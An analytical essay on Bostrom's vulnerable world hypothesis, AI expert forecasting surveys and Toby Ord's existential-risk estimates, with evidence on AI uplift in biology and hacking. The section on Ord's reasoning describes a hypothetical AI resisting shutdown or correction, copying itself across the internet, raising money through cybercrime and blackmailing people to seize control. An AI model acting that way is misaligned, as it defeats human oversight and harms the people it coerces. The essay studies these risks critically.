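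Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people the cost would be $1.12 trillion, which is below 1% only if world GDP exceeds $112 trillion. In 2019, when the paper appeared, world GDP was a little under $90 trillion at market exchange rates but above $130 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The claim was therefore true only at purchasing power parity. At market rates, which are better suited to internationally traded goods such as cameras and chips, the share was about 1.2%. World GDP has since passed $112 trillion at market rates too. The $140 figure is less certain than the GDP figures because Bostrom assumes it rather than estimating it.

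Policing would not be enough where states are the danger, as when one can safely strike first. It would also fail against a disease that could kill billions if even one state refused to monitor its citizens. For these cases Bostrom wants global governance strong enough to make states comply. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could provide this as well as a world government could.

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives us one reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against, so he stops short of calling for a surveillance state. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

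### The price in freedom

Bostrom mostly concedes the objection that surveillance and world government could be worse than the dangers they are meant to prevent. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no independent country would be left to try something better. He also mentions that an AI police force could free rulers from the fear of revolt that now keeps them from killing their own people.

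Bostrom says little more about these harms because he considers them well known. This is a serious gap, because his low threshold for devastation strengthens the objection. A world could recover from losing 15% of its people but not from a permanent tyranny, so someone who cares mainly about the long-term future could accept the hypothesis and still reject the Panopticon.

Bostrom's best reply is "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies would have to approve before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed, with names and faces removed where possible. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Both replies have some force, but the safeguard works only while the approving bodies stay independent, and a government that can watch everyone is well placed to end their independence.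 Bostrom leaves open how likely such a system is to work.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a peer-reviewed reply in *Global Policy*, Ćirković adds that repression may create the very people the police are looking for. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković concludes that fighting totalitarianism would also shrink the apocalyptic residual. A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect. By Bostrom's arithmetic, if halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5 to 10 points, doubling it raises the risk by about as much.

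### Waiting until the danger is visible

A more moderate critic might accept surveillance in an emergency but see no reason to build it now. Bostrom answers that there may be no time to build it once the emergency begins. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to kill millions, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. International agreement can take even longer. The superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war for decades and spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, but never got rid of them.

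He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. Waiting is also risky, because frightened people accept harsh measures. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

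The argument about timing is strongest for a sudden discovery that anyone can use with common materials. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom allows that a new weapon might require expert skills and special equipment for several years before ordinary people could use it. In that case, screening the staff of a few laboratories could provide much of the protection needed while governments prepared broader measures. He also acknowledges that countries cooperated successfully to protect the ozone layer.

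### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

The hypothesis sets no date, so no amount of survival can refute it. Suppose each major invention has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball. The chance of drawing a thousand safe ones in a row is then $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A long safe record is therefore poor evidence that the risk is zero, and the next thousand inventions would still carry a 63% chance of disaster. The calculation is not evidence that the true figure is anywhere near one in a thousand.

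It is easier to test whether small groups are gaining the power to do more damage. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worried that planning around extreme but very unlikely cases leads to bad policy, just as unusual court cases can lead to bad law. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the easy-nukes story as a forecast, but it is weaker against Bostrom's limited claim, because the absence of a trend does not rule out a sudden discovery.

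Ćirković proposes looking inside the urn by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers could find the black balls and avoid drawing them. He thinks this could be done without understanding every technology, just as a mechanic can know which car parts tend to fail without understanding all of them. He somewhat overstates his difference with Bostrom, who also modifies the urn so that the feel of a ball gives clues to its color. The map would also be dangerous, since the apocalyptic residual could use it to find black balls.

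### What AI had changed by 2026

Biology offers the most plausible real version of easy nukes, and Ord estimates a 1-in-30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet without AI, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off.

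Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and in an analysis pooling all five tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models may have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

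The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It cannot exclude a moderate effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. In some ways the work was easier than it would be in reality, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks. For Bostrom's purposes, the people to study are the most capable members of the apocalyptic residual, not average beginners.

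In computer hacking, the evidence comes from real attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software meant for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI systems. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and the damage ranged from outages to compromised systems. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the officials thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attacks are noisy and so easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier.

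These reports support one part of Bostrom's Type-1 story, that better tools let more people do harm. The officials gave neither a count of attacks nor a measure of the damage each attacker did with and without AI, so the reports are not the data series Hanson asked for. The harm was also far less than the death of 15% of humanity. Most hackers have goals other than mass destruction, and the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change those goals much.

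Hacking is also a useful test of whether defensive technology will keep up. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI is helping developers find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in one month. But an NCSC official warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 1 December, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). The NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch flaws within hours. Such defenses are possible because software owners can repair their systems once they know of a flaw, whereas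 nobody in the easy-nukes story could change the laws of physics.

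## Expert judgement in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and Toby Ord's risk estimates

FHI researchers used expert judgement to estimate when advanced AI would arrive and how probable disaster was, which Bostrom's race model and urn metaphor do not do. They drew on it first in the 2016 survey and then in Ord's *The Precipice*, whose estimate of the risk from AI is based partly on that survey.

### The survey and its headline numbers

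Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had run a smaller survey in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by a date between 2040 and 2050. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used a stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They defined HLMI as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

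The survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. People with strong views on a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the team left the subject out of the invitation. Respondents were similar in seniority and country of origin to a sample of those who did not reply.

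Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average reaches 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls, so the 45-year figure depends partly on the method.

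Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74 years. Seniority and citation counts did not predict respondents' forecasts. If knowledge of the field were driving the forecasts, the most accomplished researchers would probably give earlier or later dates than the rest, so the regional gap looks more like a difference in local opinion.

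The median respondent gave a 20% chance that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely good" and a 5% chance that it would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI was 10%. This estimate matters for the race model, in which the first team to succeed decides everyone's future. Most of these researchers thought such a sudden lead was unlikely, but few ruled it out.

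### Forty-five years or 122

Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group a slightly different question. They asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which they called full automation of labor. The forecast probability of this reached 50% only after 122 years.

The two answers do not fit together. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation therefore cannot come after HLMI, and for any year $t$,

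$$P(\text{HLMI by } t) \le P(\text{full automation by } t).$$

The respondents instead placed full automation 77 years after HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports an even starker contrast among people who assigned probabilities to fixed dates. Their median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

Different people answered each question, so no one had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have imagined employers actually replacing all workers,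 although the question was only about feasibility.

Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out from what the question brought to mind. For the forecasts to be consistent, either the HLMI date would have to be later or the full automation date earlier, and the survey doesn't show which. Either date quoted alone therefore reflects the question's wording as much as respondents' beliefs.

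### The reruns

The team repeated the survey in 2022 and, with authors from six publication venues instead of two, in October 2023.

| Survey | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the second and third surveys. It was reasonable for researchers to update on them, but the jump in their forecasts suggests they had not foreseen much about these products. The contradiction between forecasts for tasks and for occupations appeared in all three surveys, as did a second wording effect. In 2023, respondents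 who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

The estimates of catastrophe were steadier. In 2023 the team asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four different ways, and the median was 5% or 10% each time. Critics suspect that worried people answer such surveys more often. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the sample was not packed with activists. A self-selected group can give very different answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of a Harvard audience chose the 40–60% range on nearly the same question.

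The 5% figure is still hard to interpret because the questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

In October 2025, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' version of the 2023 survey. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and was still promising its results at the end of October 2025. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

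### Checking the forecasts

The 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and many of these dates have now passed. Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts as of February 2023 with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. For $N$ forecasts with probabilities $p_i$, and outcomes $o_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not,

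$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. By Levermore's count, they had expected about nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. They would have scored worse if they had put every date 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer.

Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace right, since nobody knew the total in advance, but their score shows little skill at telling which milestones would come first. Levermore found that shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, which suggests some skill, though he tried only one random shuffle. His method of rounding probabilities down probably also hurt the researchers'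 score a little.

The researchers' biggest miss since the 2016 survey has been in mathematics. They gave AI even odds of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025, about 25 years before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90.

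The 2016 respondents estimated that AI would routinely prove theorems fit for top journals by around 2059. The 2023 respondents moved that date up to about 2045, and gave even odds that AI would solve long-standing problems, such as those on the Millennium Prize list, by about 2050.

Other milestones were late. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds by 2019, and that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about the end of 2021. Levermore judged that neither had happened by February 2023. He found that progress was faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and games. A single average date for "AI" therefore obscures errors in opposite directions. This is a problem for forecasting HLMI, which arrives only when AI has mastered the slowest task.

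Professional forecasters have made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had both underestimated progress on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. In spring 2026 the institute asked a new panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

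The same panel also gave dates for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

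The panel's dates are for an easier milestone than HLMI, which the 2023 survey put at 2047. The panel's AGI has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals on most of their non-physical tasks, and may cost up to five times as much as they do. It should arrive well before HLMI, so although the dates are close, the 2026 panel was in effect more cautious than the 2023 respondents, despite three more years of rapid progress.

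### Ord's table

Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from each major source over the next hundred years, counting from 2020.

| Source | Chance within a century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
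| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord warns that he intends his figures only as orders of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. He also assumes that humanity will respond to the dangers as they become clearer. If it carried on as usual, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3.

Nuclear war ranks far below AI because Ord expects that survivors could probably rebuild.

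### How he gets to one in ten

Ord begins by observing that humans control their own future, and that of gorillas, because of their intelligence and ability to cooperate rather than their strength. AI researchers are trying to build systems that surpass people in both respects. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals that match human values, which are too complicated to write down and hard to infer from behavior. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist being switched off or corrected, since either would stop it from achieving them.

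Ord imagines an AI system gaining control without an army of robots, by copying itself across the internet, getting money through cybercrime, and persuading or blackmailing people into helping it. He points out that dictators such as Hitler and Stalin came to control millions of people without great physical strength of their own. He calls the argument for existential risk from AI the most speculative case for a major risk in his book.

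He uses the 2016 survey at two points. It shows him that experts regard HLMI as more likely than not within a century, and that half of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. He finds the second result remarkable, since few fields have researchers who think their ultimate goal might turn out so badly. In an interview with the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he split his own figure in two. There is about a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance of getting through that transition still in charge of the future:

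$$0.5 \times (1-0.8) = 0.1.$$

Only the first factor has much support from the survey, and even that depends on how the question was worded. Ord's 50% chance of arrival by 2120 falls between the survey's two forecasts. The HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2061, which would make arrival by 2120 considerably more likely than Ord estimates, while the forecast for full automation reaches 50% only in 2138, which would make it less likely.

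The second factor, a 20% chance of failure, is Ord's own judgement and is four times the median respondent's 5%. Using 5% instead would give a risk of 2.5%, or 1 in 40, just outside the range he allows. Using the 2023 survey's mean of 9% would give 4.5%, which is inside the range. The recent speed of AI progress supports a higher estimate. If the chance of arrival this century is now 90% and the chance of failure stays at 20%, the risk is 18%, higher than Ord's original estimate for all risks combined.

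### No track record

Natural risks can be estimated from a long record. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 300 per century, they would have had only a 0.1% chance of surviving this long. There is no such record for AI. A skeptic can reasonably say that Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI is a guess, although it is presented in the same form as the asteroid figure, which is based on counts of craters and tracked objects.

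Ord accepts that the figure expresses his degree of belief, and he gives a number because readers would take a phrase like "serious risk" to mean anything from 1% to 50%. He also rejects treating a risk as zero until data prove otherwise. That may be a sensible rule for announcing a scientific discovery, but someone deciding how much to spend on safety needs a best guess. This argument answers the demand for proof but does not show that the best guess is 10% rather than 1%.

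Other careful forecasters have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, Ezra Karger and colleagues had experts and superforecasters debate existential risks for months. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Part of the gap with Ord comes from scope, because he also counts futures in which people survive but AI has permanently taken control, and his estimate covers a period that ends twenty years later. These differences seem unlikely to explain why his estimate is 26 times the superforecasters'. His figure also covers only unaligned AI, so it leaves out the large danger of a tyrant using an obedient AI.

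### Five percent, or one in fifteen million

Karger and colleagues also found that such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When they asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Other graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

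The low answer of 1 in 15 million is too low for all causes combined, since Ord's table puts the risk from asteroids alone at 1 in a million per century. The lightning example presumably pulled people toward very small numbers, just as a percentage scale pulls them toward whole ones. AI Impacts argues that AI researchers are less susceptible to such effects, because someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%, and because respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Both points are plausible, but nobody has run the experiment on the researchers themselves. Ord's figure is less vulnerable to this problem because he built it from two parts, neither of them tiny, though his 20% could still be an anchored guess.

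### What a high risk implies

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the use people make of estimates like Ord's. Suppose every century is worth $v$ and carries the same risk $r$ of ending everything. Those who survive this century can then expect a future worth $v/r$. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by $r$, so the gain is

$$r \times \frac{v}{r} = v.$$

If existential risk is the same every century, eliminating it for one century adds only the value of one century, however large the risk. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century forever, civilization will probably end soon anyway, and the astronomical stakes of Bostrom's 2003 argument disappear.

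Ord makes a similar calculation in an appendix to *The Precipice*, but he does not expect the risk to stay constant. He thinks humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and could reach lasting safety afterwards. If the risk fell to the natural level of 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, removing a 1-in-6 risk now would add about 1,700 centuries to humanity's expected future. The case for treating existential risk as an overriding priority therefore also depends on a forecast of how safe distant centuries will be, for which there is even less evidence than for the risk this century. People who expect to live through this century do not need that forecast, because a 1-in-6 chance of catastrophe would be reason enough to act.

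### The estimates four years on

In "The Precipice Revisited" (2024), Ord described how the main risks had changed but gave no new table. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were on a better path and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme warming scenarios. He thought the risk from nuclear weapons had grown with the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race.

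Ord saw some changes that raised the risk from AI and others that lowered it. When he wrote the book, the most impressive systems were agents such as AlphaGo that learned by pursuing a score. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up much about human values, and the early ones did not pursue goals of their own. But the success of ChatGPT had set off a commercial race between the largest technology companies. Governments, however, had begun to take the risk seriously, including at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

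The reassurance about goals has since weakened, because developers now train language models to work as agents on long tasks, partly with the score-based methods that originally worried Ord.
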